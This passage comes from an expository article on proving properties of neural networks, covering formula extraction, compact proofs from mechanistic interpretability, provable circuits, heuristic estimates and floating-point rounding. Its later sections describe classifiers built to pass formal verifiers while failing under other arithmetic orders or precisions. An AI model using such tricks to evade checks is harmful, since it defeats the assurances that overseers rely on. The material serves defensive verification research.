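Partial lists may also work well because each region's surroundings are fairly simple. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. With ten inputs, the average is at most 20, even if there are trillions of regions. In a network with h layers of at most n ReLUs each, you can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (n + 1)ʰ borders, whatever the number of inputs.

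### Fitting a shorter formula

An exact list with millions of entries is technically a formula, but it is too long to read, so researchers often accept a shorter approximation. One method, symbolic regression, searches for a short expression that fits a set of input-output pairs, which in this case come from the network itself. A program builds candidate expressions from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and the exponential function. It scores each candidate for accuracy and length, then changes and recombines the best ones.

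Networks can also help with the search. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a network on the data and uses it to look for structure. If the network's output barely changes when x and y increase by the same amount, for instance, the formula probably depends only on x − y, and the search can replace two variables with one. The program recovered all 100 test equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, compared with 71 for earlier software. A short formula was known to exist in this test, but there may be none for a network that recognises cats.

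Another approach is to train a network that is easier to translate. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the nodes only add. This is less restrictive than it may sound. Multiplication, for example, needs only sums and squares:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

A theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold shows that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function on a box. But these one-variable functions can be extremely irregular, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a readable formula.

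After training, a user can inspect each curve and replace it with a familiar function of similar shape. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They train a network, remove unnecessary connections, recognise the remaining curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, and adjust the constants.

The adjustable curves are usually cubic splines, which are cubic polynomials joined so that the slope and the second derivative are continuous. The composition check therefore proves that the whole network has a continuous second derivative, whatever its weights are, but the third derivative may jump where two polynomials meet. Replacing the splines with sines and exponentials produces an infinitely differentiable function, but it differs from the trained one.

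### From a network to a program

Some networks carry out a procedure that no single equation describes well. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS that translates small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each item. MIPS works roughly as follows:

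1. Train a network on the task, keeping it as small as possible.
2. Change the coordinates of the state so that the weights become simpler.
3. If the states fall into tight clusters, assign whole numbers or bits to the clusters.
4. Record how each input changes the state, and search for a short formula that reproduces these changes.
5. Write the formula as Python code.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding two binary numbers. MIPS solved 32, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 did not solve when asked to write the programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total, but it dates from 2023, so its result is little evidence of how MIPS compares with current language models. The success rate of MIPS was also measured only on tasks with known, exact answers and on networks chosen to be small.

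Binary addition shows what it would take to prove that such a program matches the network. When we add two binary numbers from right to left, the only thing to remember is whether there is a carry. Suppose the network's state is a single number that is close to 0 for "no carry" and close to 1 for "carry". There are two possible carries and four possible pairs of digits, which makes eight cases. In each case, we could use a verifier to prove that

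- if the state is within 0.1 of the correct value, the next state is also within 0.1 of its correct value; and
- the output is within 0.1 of the correct digit.

If the starting state is within 0.1 of 0, it follows by induction that the network's rounded outputs give the correct sum for numbers of any length, so eight proofs about small intervals would cover infinitely many inputs.

Testing can't replace these proofs. If the error in the state starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step, the network passes tests on short numbers, but after nine steps the error exceeds 0.5 and rounding gives the wrong carry.

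*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites this work and applies program synthesis to attention. Attention is harder to match exactly because softmax gives every word a positive share of the attention, so a program that attends only to the previous word can at best be a close approximation.

### What a proof about the formula shows

Let c = −0.99, so that N(x) = x for positive x and 0.99x for negative x. Symbolic regression on N's outputs between −1 and 1 might well return the formula g(x) = x. This formula is within 0.01 of N everywhere on that interval, but g is smooth, so it misses N's kink at 0.

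A proof about g is useful for verifying N only if we can also prove a bound on the difference between them. If |N(x) − g(x)| is at most ε for every x in the domain, some properties of g carry over to N in a weaker form, and others don't carry over.

| Proved about the formula g | What follows for the network N |
| --- | --- |
| g is at most b | N is at most b + ε |
| g is larger at x than at y by more than 2ε | N is larger at x than at y |
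| g never decreases | N never falls by more than 2ε as x rises |
| g has Lipschitz constant L | at inputs a distance r apart, N's outputs differ by at most L·r + 2ε |
| g is continuous | N has no jump larger than 2ε, but may have smaller ones |
| g is smooth | nothing about smoothness |

The sine function illustrates the last row. If we divide the interval from 0 to 2π into 23 equal parts of width h and join the points on the sine curve at their ends with straight lines, the resulting function differs from sin x by at most h²/8, which is about 0.0093. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this function exactly, so it stays within 0.01 of sin x on the whole interval, but it has 22 kinks. Using more points would reduce the error, but no ReLU network matches sin x exactly on any interval, because a ReLU network that is smooth on an interval is affine there.

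A formula with a kink can also closely approximate a smooth network. Suppose a network computes ln(1 + eᵏˣ)/k. Its output is within (ln 2)/k of ReLU(x) for every x, so with k = 100 the difference is less than 0.007. But ReLU(x) has a kink at x = 0, and the network doesn't.

A small ε doesn't limit how steep N can be, since a zigzag can rise by 0.01 over a distance of one billionth, a slope of ten million. To transfer a Lipschitz bound from g to N, we also need to bound the difference between their slopes. If the slopes of N and g differ by at most δ wherever N has one, and g has Lipschitz constant L, then N has a Lipschitz constant of at most L + δ. The slope of N can then change by at most 2δ at a kink, but N is still not smooth.

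#### Proving the bound

Symbolic regression reports the error only at the inputs it has tried, so it does not bound the error at other inputs. For a network with one input, we can find a bound from the exact list of its pieces. For example, N with c = 1 is |x|, which we can compare to the formula x² for x between −1 and 1. On the right-hand piece, the difference is x − x². It is 0 at both ends and largest at x = ½, where its slope, 1 − 2x, is zero and the difference is ¼. The left-hand piece is a mirror image, so |x| is within ¼ of x² on the whole interval.

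A blog post, *Stupid Z3Py Tricks Strikes Back*, uses a general-purpose solver instead. It trains a network with hidden layers of 20 and 25 ReLUs to imitate the Chebyshev polynomial

T₄(x) = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1,

which is shaped like a W between −1 and 1. The code copies the trained weights into Z3, an SMT solver, and writes each ReLU as an "if" expression. It then asks Z3 for an x between −1 and 1 where the network and the polynomial differ by at least 0.5. If there is none, the error is below 0.5 everywhere. The post describes the error near the ends of the interval as around 0.5, so the answer for a particular trained network could go either way. Its author expects Z3 to manage this toy problem but doubts that the approach would scale to realistic networks.

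Proving that the network stays within 0.5 of T₄ would reveal much about its shape, even though T₄ itself only ranges from −1 to 1. T₄ is 1 at −1, 0 and 1, and it is −1 at ±1/√2. The network would therefore be at least 0.5 at the first three inputs and at most −0.5 at the other two. Since it is continuous, it would have to cross zero at least four times. Its slope would also have to change sign at least three times, so the network would have at least three kinks, even though the formula is smooth.

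With many inputs, proving the bound can be as hard as verifying the network directly. The network f from the satisfiability proof is zero everywhere except, possibly, in a tiny cube near one corner, so symbolic regression on random inputs would almost certainly return the formula 0. With 20 variables, f reaches 1/21 if the logical formula is satisfiable. Proving that f is within 0.01 of 0 for every input would therefore prove that the logical formula is unsatisfiable. The bound can thus be hard to prove even when the formula that replaces the network is short, but we have to prove it only once and can then use it with any number of proofs about that formula.

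## Does understanding how a network works make it easier to prove things about it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Researchers propose what each part computes, then test the proposal by removing or altering parts and seeing how the output changes.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof by ruling out cases. In N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x), for example, the two ReLUs are never on together, so we can check two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, instead of four on/off combinations. With 20 such pairs, the number of cases falls from about a trillion to about a million.

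A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to avoid checking every input. The proof's length and the tightness of its bound then measure how good the explanation is. Without an explanation, we can give a short proof of something useless, such as "the network is right at least 0% of the time", or get an exact result by running the network on every input. A good explanation gives a short proof with a fairly tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. A wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, but the proof is still sound as long as it checks the explanation against the weights.

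### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer and no ReLUs, and they differ only in their random starting points. On average, they answer 99.92% of inputs correctly.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Because this check covers every input, it is a proof, unlike the tests in earlier sections.

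To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks compute their answers. Every number in the input adds points to each of the 64 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the most points. Attention determines how much weight each number's points get. In the trained networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number gets about 480 times the weight of one that is 5 lower. Except for some very small numbers, most of each number's points go to the answer equal to that number. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending to it and copying it.

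The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number also has a small effect on the answer through a path that bypasses attention.

### How each piece of understanding shortens the proof

Suppose the input is 50, 10, 30, 20, and we want to prove that the network doesn't answer 49. Each number in the input either helps 49 against 50 or hurts it. Let C be the combined effect of 50 and 20, and let g(10) and g(30) be the effects of the other two. If we ignore the order of the numbers, 50 beats 49 when

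C + g(10) + g(30) < 0.

Suppose we have already checked the inputs 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. Then C + 2g(10) and C + 2g(30) are both negative, so their average is negative too. That average is the sum above, so we only have to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

Gross and colleagues assume the worst possible order and compute the effects of each path through the network in advance. Their proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. On average, it proves that a network is right on at least 95.3% of inputs. They call the proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.

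An even shorter proof uses how quickly attention falls below the largest number, so it doesn't have to check every combination of three numbers. If every smaller number is, say, at least 5 below the largest, the largest gets nearly all the attention. The proof can then assume the worst case for smaller numbers in that range without checking which ones they are. It counts inputs with a closer runner-up as wrong, even though the network may get them right. This proof takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

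Much of that guarantee depends on how terms are grouped. Suppose a sum has two parts, y and −y, with y between 0 and 63. Minimising each part separately gives 0 − 63 = −63, although the sum is always 0. Moving the shared y from one part to the other before minimising gives the correct minimum, 0. Gross and colleagues do the same with averages, because they know which parts of the calculation vary mainly with which number. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

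| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | separate paths, averaging, small effect of order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | also the rapid fall in attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without regrouping terms | the same, less the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with cheaper bounds on attention | a single dominant pattern in the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

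In the last proof, the time needed to bound the attention scores grows more slowly with the size of the network, but the total time doesn't, because calculating how many points each number adds to each answer takes as long as before.

Gross and colleagues also measure how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that someone who accepted its account of the network would still have to look up. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰ numbers, 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs about 2¹² or 2¹³. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained but to give looser bounds.

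Among proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation of the network also tends to give a tighter bound. Some proofs assume that the attention scores rise with the number and hardly depend on anything else. These proofs gave tighter bounds for networks that fit this pattern better. Even in the proof strategy with the clearest trend, though, fit explained only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

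The method saves far more computation when there are more inputs. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. For 5 and 10 numbers, the guarantees were 94.1% and 91.4%.

These guarantees are about a share of all inputs. A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs may not identify the other 5%, and an attacker could search for inputs that the network gets wrong. Verification tools, by contrast, usually cover every input in a small box.

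### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs have difficulty with the parts of the network that the account leaves out. The attention scores for every pair of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four smaller matrices. The strongest pattern in this table is about 600 times as strong as the next. A proof can avoid multiplying the full matrices by separating out the main patterns in each one and bounding the product of what remains.

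What remains looks like noise and has little effect. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. For comparison, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 in the same units. But bounds that avoid the multiplication can be much larger:

| How to bound the effect of the remainder | Bound |
| --- | --- |
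| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and take the spectral norm | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four spectral norms | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so it takes little computation. But a bound of 2,732 is about six times the difference in score between the numbers 0 and 63, so it is too loose to rule out the remainder outweighing the mechanism.

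The bounds that take little compute are so large because they assume that the errors in each matrix line up with the errors in the next in the worst possible way. The product of layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant for the same reason. A sum of 10,000 terms, each 1 or −1, could be as large as 10,000, but if the signs are unrelated it will usually be between −200 and 200. A proof can't use the smaller figure unless it shows that the positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

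Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't build up, and that we can only show they don't by multiplying everything out. If so, understanding the mechanism better would not always lead to a shorter proof.

### Addition as the area under a curve

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a network with 512 ReLUs. This network adds two numbers modulo 59, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out how such networks represent numbers as points on circles, but could describe what the ReLU layer does only by running it on every input.

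Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c, and a frequency k that sets how fast the points move around a circle, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each ReLU supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ, and its weights supply the width of a rectangle. Adding up the rectangles approximates the area under the curve.

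This account lets us bound the error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve's slope is at most 2 in absolute value, so at a distance r from the point where a ReLU evaluates the curve, the rectangle's height differs from the curve's by at most 2r. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of ReLUs and gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

The bound is valid but loose. A ReLU is the sum of a straight part, x/2, and a bent part, |x|/2. For the bent part, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, while the proved bounds were 48% to 70%. The bound adds up the sizes of the rectangles' errors, even though many of these errors cancel because one rectangle is too high where its neighbour is too low. Yip and colleagues didn't find a way to prove that cancellation with little computation. Their result concerns the output of one layer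 and doesn't establish how many addition problems the network gets right.

They trained 151 networks to test how general the account is. In 100 of them, every ReLU had the same main frequency in its input weights as in its output weights, as the account requires. The integral was also accurate for most frequencies in these networks, and there the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that didn't use the integral.

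### A test between rival explanations

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Two groups studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to output. The groups published different explanations of how the same kind of network does this.

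In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined parts of both accounts with structure that both groups had missed. To test the combined account, they used it to build an idealised version of each network, then bounded how far the real outputs could be from the ideal ones. If the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is too large for this difference to reverse, the real network is also correct. The same step is used when a formula replaces a network and the difference between their outputs is bounded.

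The combined account gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Using only the earlier accounts, Wu and colleagues could not find a useful guarantee that was faster to check than brute force. This is good evidence that the combined account is more complete, but weaker evidence that understanding saves time, because the proof was only three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs. For the other 55% of the networks, the lower bounds don't show whether the account is wrong or the proof is too loose.

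### Circuits with guarantees

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits instead of complete explanations. A circuit is a part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. To test one, researchers replace the activity in the rest of the network with fixed values, such as zero, and check whether the output stays nearly the same on a sample of inputs.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced testing on a sample with a proof. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which only the circuit is active, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in a small region around each example. Their program starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, leaving it out if the proof still succeeds.

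| Task | Circuits from samples that hold throughout the region | Average parts, from samples | Average parts, with proof | Time with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small colour pictures | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second in each case, but most of its circuits failed for some input in the region. The proven circuits are only slightly larger, and by construction they all work for every input in the region. Hadad and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they varied the values that replace the rest of the network. Of the circuits found by replacing the rest of the network with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% still worked for every combination of values that the other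 parts could have across a region of inputs.

A proof that a circuit is sufficient doesn't show that it is the only explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One node computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", and one is always 0. The two copies in each pair cancel, so the output is x₂. The x₂ node alone is a sufficient circuit, but so is one x₁ node with one "exactly one" node, and the two circuits share no nodes.

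Removing parts one at a time can also stop while the circuit still contains unnecessary parts. In a circuit made up of the node for x₂ and the two nodes for x₁, no single node can be removed because the two x₁ nodes cancel each other, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that their program avoids this problem if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they describe stronger versions of the guarantee for which this condition holds.

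In this method, understanding a network depends on being able to verify it, rather than the reverse, so it can't be used on networks that are too large for verification tools. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, studies what to do when a proof would be too long. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For the sum of 10,000 terms, this would give an estimated typical size of about 100 without a proof that the signs are unrelated.

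*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses this idea to estimate a network's average output on normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running it on any input. The program computes the mean of every node in a layer and how the nodes vary together, then uses these figures to compute the same ones for the next layer. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

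If x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both have mean 1/√(2π), so the mean of N is (1 + c)/√(2π), or about 0.4·(1 + c). This is exact because N has only one layer of ReLUs. If c = 1, then N(x) = |x| is never negative, so an added node that computes ReLU(−N(x)) is always 0. But if we keep only the mean and standard deviation of |x| and treat it as normal, we get a mean of 0.026 for the node and a 9% chance that it is positive. Using higher-order cumulants can correct such errors but takes more computation.

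Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 nodes per layer. It was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, across budgets spanning a factor of about ten million. In some cases its squared error was over 100 times smaller. They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method's running time grows more slowly with the width n than that of sampling, by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

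The advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer. This matters for safety because sampling usually misses very rare failures, while an estimate from the weights doesn't require observing them.

But the theorem limits the error only on average over random choices of weights, so without a proof, the estimate for a particular network could be badly wrong. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and someone could build a network whose parts are related in ways that the estimate ignores. For the two-layer network f from the satisfiability proof, even a close estimate of the average output wouldn't show whether f is ever positive.

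An estimate is also harder for others to check than a proof, because it depends on whether the assumption of independence was reasonable. And some properties aren't averages, such as whether a network has a kink. We can't determine this from the average output, because moving or smoothing one kink may change the average by less than we can detect.

### Will understanding make proofs possible for large models?

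One view is that researchers will be able to prove properties of large models as they learn how those models work. Gross and colleagues regard this as an open question, but argue that compact proofs are hard to find because networks are hard to understand. On this view, what looks like noise may be a mechanism nobody has recognised yet.

In the addition networks, for example, part of the remainder did have an explanation. Each ReLU responds mainly to one frequency and weakly to others. Yip and colleagues found that the strongest of the weaker frequencies is nearly always twice the main one. They also found that it raises the right answer's score for some pairs of inputs where the main mechanism barely separates right from wrong answers.

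The opposing view is that some of the remainder has no explanation, and that this will make proofs fail for large models. The bounds of 97 and 2,732 on an effect smaller than 1.85 support this view, and they come from only four matrices in one layer. Depth would make the problem worse, since a bound that overestimated the error by a factor of 3 in each layer would be too large by a factor of about 530,000 after 12 layers.

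The success with 20 numbers shows that a proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test, but those networks had only one attention layer and a task with a simple, exact answer. The addition and rearrangement networks were also shallow, with a single layer of ReLUs. A proof about a large language model would have to control errors that pass through many layers, and none of these results shows that a compact proof can do that.

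## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the network as it runs?

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern a network that calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which are like scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits after a leading 1, which gives 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) just below 1, twice that just above 1, and 2 just above 2²⁴ (about 17 million), where the format has no odd numbers. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for neural networks, has 8. After each operation, the computer rounds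 the result to a number that the format contains.

### A table instead of a curve

A 32-bit format can represent at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, numbers. A computer running N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x) in this format could therefore compute the output for every possible input in minutes, which would show whether N has a given property on that machine. A network with 784 inputs has far too many possible combinations of input values to check this way.

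The word "smooth" doesn't literally apply to such a table. A derivative is a limit as the step between inputs shrinks to zero, but here the step can't be smaller than the gap to the next number. Continuity does apply, but every finite table is continuous, because a small enough interval around any input contains no other input.

A useful claim about the deployed network therefore has two parts: the real-valued network has the property, and the deployed output is within ε of the real-valued output for every input in the domain. Properties then carry over to the deployed network in the same weakened form as they do from a formula to a network.

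For N, ε is tiny. Only the multiplication by c needs rounding, and only when x is negative. For x between −1 and 1 and a 32-bit c with absolute value at most 1, the error is at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

### Rounding a weight

An exact property can change even when ε is tiny. Let c = −(1 − 2⁻²⁴), which is a valid 32-bit weight. N then has slope 1 − 2⁻²⁴ to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so it has a kink at 0. If we convert the weights to bfloat16 to save memory, c rounds to −1, because that format has no numbers between −1 and −(1 − 2⁻⁸). N(x) then equals x, which has no kink.

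Rounding can also create a kink. On paper,

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(−x)

equals 0.3x. But 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have infinitely many binary digits, so the computer has to round them. In the 64-bit format, the stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to slightly more than 0.3, while the stored version of 0.3 is slightly less. The network with the stored weights therefore has a kink, where the slope changes by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A proof of smoothness has to use the weights in the file that will run, not an earlier or more precise version of them.

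The calculations add more rounding. If c = −(1 − 2⁻²⁴) again and x = −(1 + 2⁻²³), the 32-bit number just below −1, then the exact value of N(x) is slightly below −1, but the computer rounds it to −1. So the property "N(x) is below −1 for every x up to −(1 + 2⁻²³)" is true for real numbers but false for the deployed network. Rounding also makes measured slopes unreliable at this scale. Between this x and −1, the deployed output changes by half as much as the input, although the slope of N there is almost exactly 1.

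### The order of addition

Floating-point results also depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

In the 64-bit format, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two of them and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0. If the computer calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets 1, the correct answer.

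A node with a thousand inputs adds up a thousand products, and the order of addition depends on the software, the processor and how many network inputs the computer handles at once. Graphics processors divide the work among many units, so the order may also vary from one run to the next. Because of rounding, the same network input can then have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed output as the set of all values that could occur, and a property holds only if it holds for all of them.

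A verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and unsound for the deployed one. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. If such a verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. But a machine that adds 1 to 2⁵³ before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier uses the machine's order, it gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] after the addition and [0, 2] after the subtraction, which contains both 0 and 1.

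Interval bounds are generally sound for the deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the network, with the same precision and rounding rule. If the machine may add them in any order, bounds computed in one order can miss an output that another order produces. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't prevent this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because they also depend on adding numbers in some order. Computing the bounds with more digits doesn't help either, because they then only describe the real-valued network more accurately.

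### What the verifiers missed

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues made digit classifiers that were 98.11% accurate in some computing environments and 0.11% accurate in others. In some cases the failure depended on whether the computer used 32 or 64 bits, and in others on the order in which it added numbers. One classifier failed depending on whether the computer processed one picture at a time or ten.

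The table shows whether each of eight verifiers detected the problem on 100 test pictures. "Missed" means the verifier reported that the classifier was robust on at least some of the pictures, even though another environment could reverse the classifier's behaviour.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy case | Order, harder case | Order, hardest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
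| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are both part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them. The classifier in the hardest case never actually failed in the eight environments they tried. They argue that a sound verifier should still reject it, because it is hard to know which orders a complex system might use.

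These classifiers were deliberately constructed, so the results don't show that ordinary networks change their behaviour this drastically. But they matter to anyone who runs a verifier on a network from an untrusted source.

Earlier work had already found smaller failures in networks that nobody had built to deceive. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained picture classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify. For some pictures, MIPVerify certified that no small change could alter the label, but Jia and Rinard found a small change that did when the network ran in PyTorch, a widely used program. They also tested five ways of computing the same kind of layer, and the rounding errors usually differed between them. Changing a single pixel by up to a millionth made the outputs fluctuate erratically, although no ReLU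 switched on or off.

Such failures are possible because a verifier accepts any positive lead for the right label, however small. If we gradually change a picture that the network classifies robustly into one that it classifies differently, the smallest lead in the surrounding box changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error. A proof for the picture at that point may be correct for real numbers and still fail on the machine. MIPVerify's solver also uses rounded arithmetic, which could cause other wrong answers.

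### A linear network that isn't linear

A rounding error is usually small compared with the number being rounded, but it can be as large as the number itself when that number is close to zero. The smallest positive number in the standard form of the 32-bit format is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ higher, so the gap between 0 and m is about eight million times as wide as the gap after m. The format has "denormal" numbers to fill the wide gap, but some software switches them off and replaces any result between −m and m with 0, which is called underflow. The sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m should be 1.9m. If we add the first two numbers first, their sum of 0.9m becomes 0, and the total is m. If we start with the last two, their sum of −0.6m becomes 0, and the total is 2.5m.

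OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) used this effect to make a network compute a nonlinear function, which it couldn't do in exact arithmetic. The network had three affine layers and no activation functions. A chain of affine maps is affine, so the composition check would correctly label the real-valued network as smooth.

With ordinary training, the network classified 94% of its training pictures of digits correctly and 92% of new ones. The researchers then scaled the values inside the network down to around m and trained it with evolution strategies, which estimate how to improve the weights by running the network with many random changes to them. They used this method because automatic differentiation treats each operation as exact and so doesn't account for underflow. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training pictures and 96.7% on new ones, and OpenAI attributes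 the gain in training accuracy to the nonlinear effects of rounding.

The last layer of this network multiplies its result by 2¹²⁵, so rounding a number just below 2⁻¹²⁶ (about 10⁻³⁸) to 0 can change the output by almost ½. Gao had considered the possibility that a network might exploit floating-point rounding to be a separate kind of failure, and had set it aside. OpenAI's experiment shows that training can produce such a network, although the researchers set this one up for that purpose.

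### Allowing for rounding error

One way to make a proof cover the deployed network is to calculate ε and require a larger margin. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error in a sum whatever the order of addition. If a node adds n products whose sizes total S, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about

n·2⁻²⁴·S,

as long as no number is too large or too small for the format. Each rounding changes a result by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its size, and each product goes through at most n roundings. With 1,000 products whose sizes total 100, the error is at most about 0.006. If these sums are the network's final scores and their inputs are exact, a lead of more than 0.012 in the real-valued network guarantees the same label on the machine.

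For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in the 64-bit format, the corresponding bound is about 3·2⁻⁵³·2⁵⁴ = 6. The true sum is 1, so a verifier using this bound could establish only that the computed result is between about −5 and 7. If the property depended on whether the result was 0 or 1, the verifier would return "unknown", which is at least sound.

In a deeper network, later layers can magnify each error by up to their Lipschitz constant. A loose Lipschitz bound therefore makes ε too large to be useful. Some programs use faster methods that rearrange the calculation instead of adding the products directly. Jia and Rinard mention verifiers that account for rounding in plain sums, but say it is unclear how well their approach would work for the faster methods.

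Another option is to fix every detail of the computing environment and have the verifier use the same order of operations as the running network. Szász and colleagues expect practical solutions to need strong assumptions of this kind, but they don't offer a verifier based on such assumptions.

### Counterexamples near the limit

Rounding causes problems for counterexamples as well as proofs. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, which changes the property being tested. For example, with c = 1, N(x) is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. If the rules allow an input error of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 counts as a counterexample because its output is 1.00005. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be correct under the rules.

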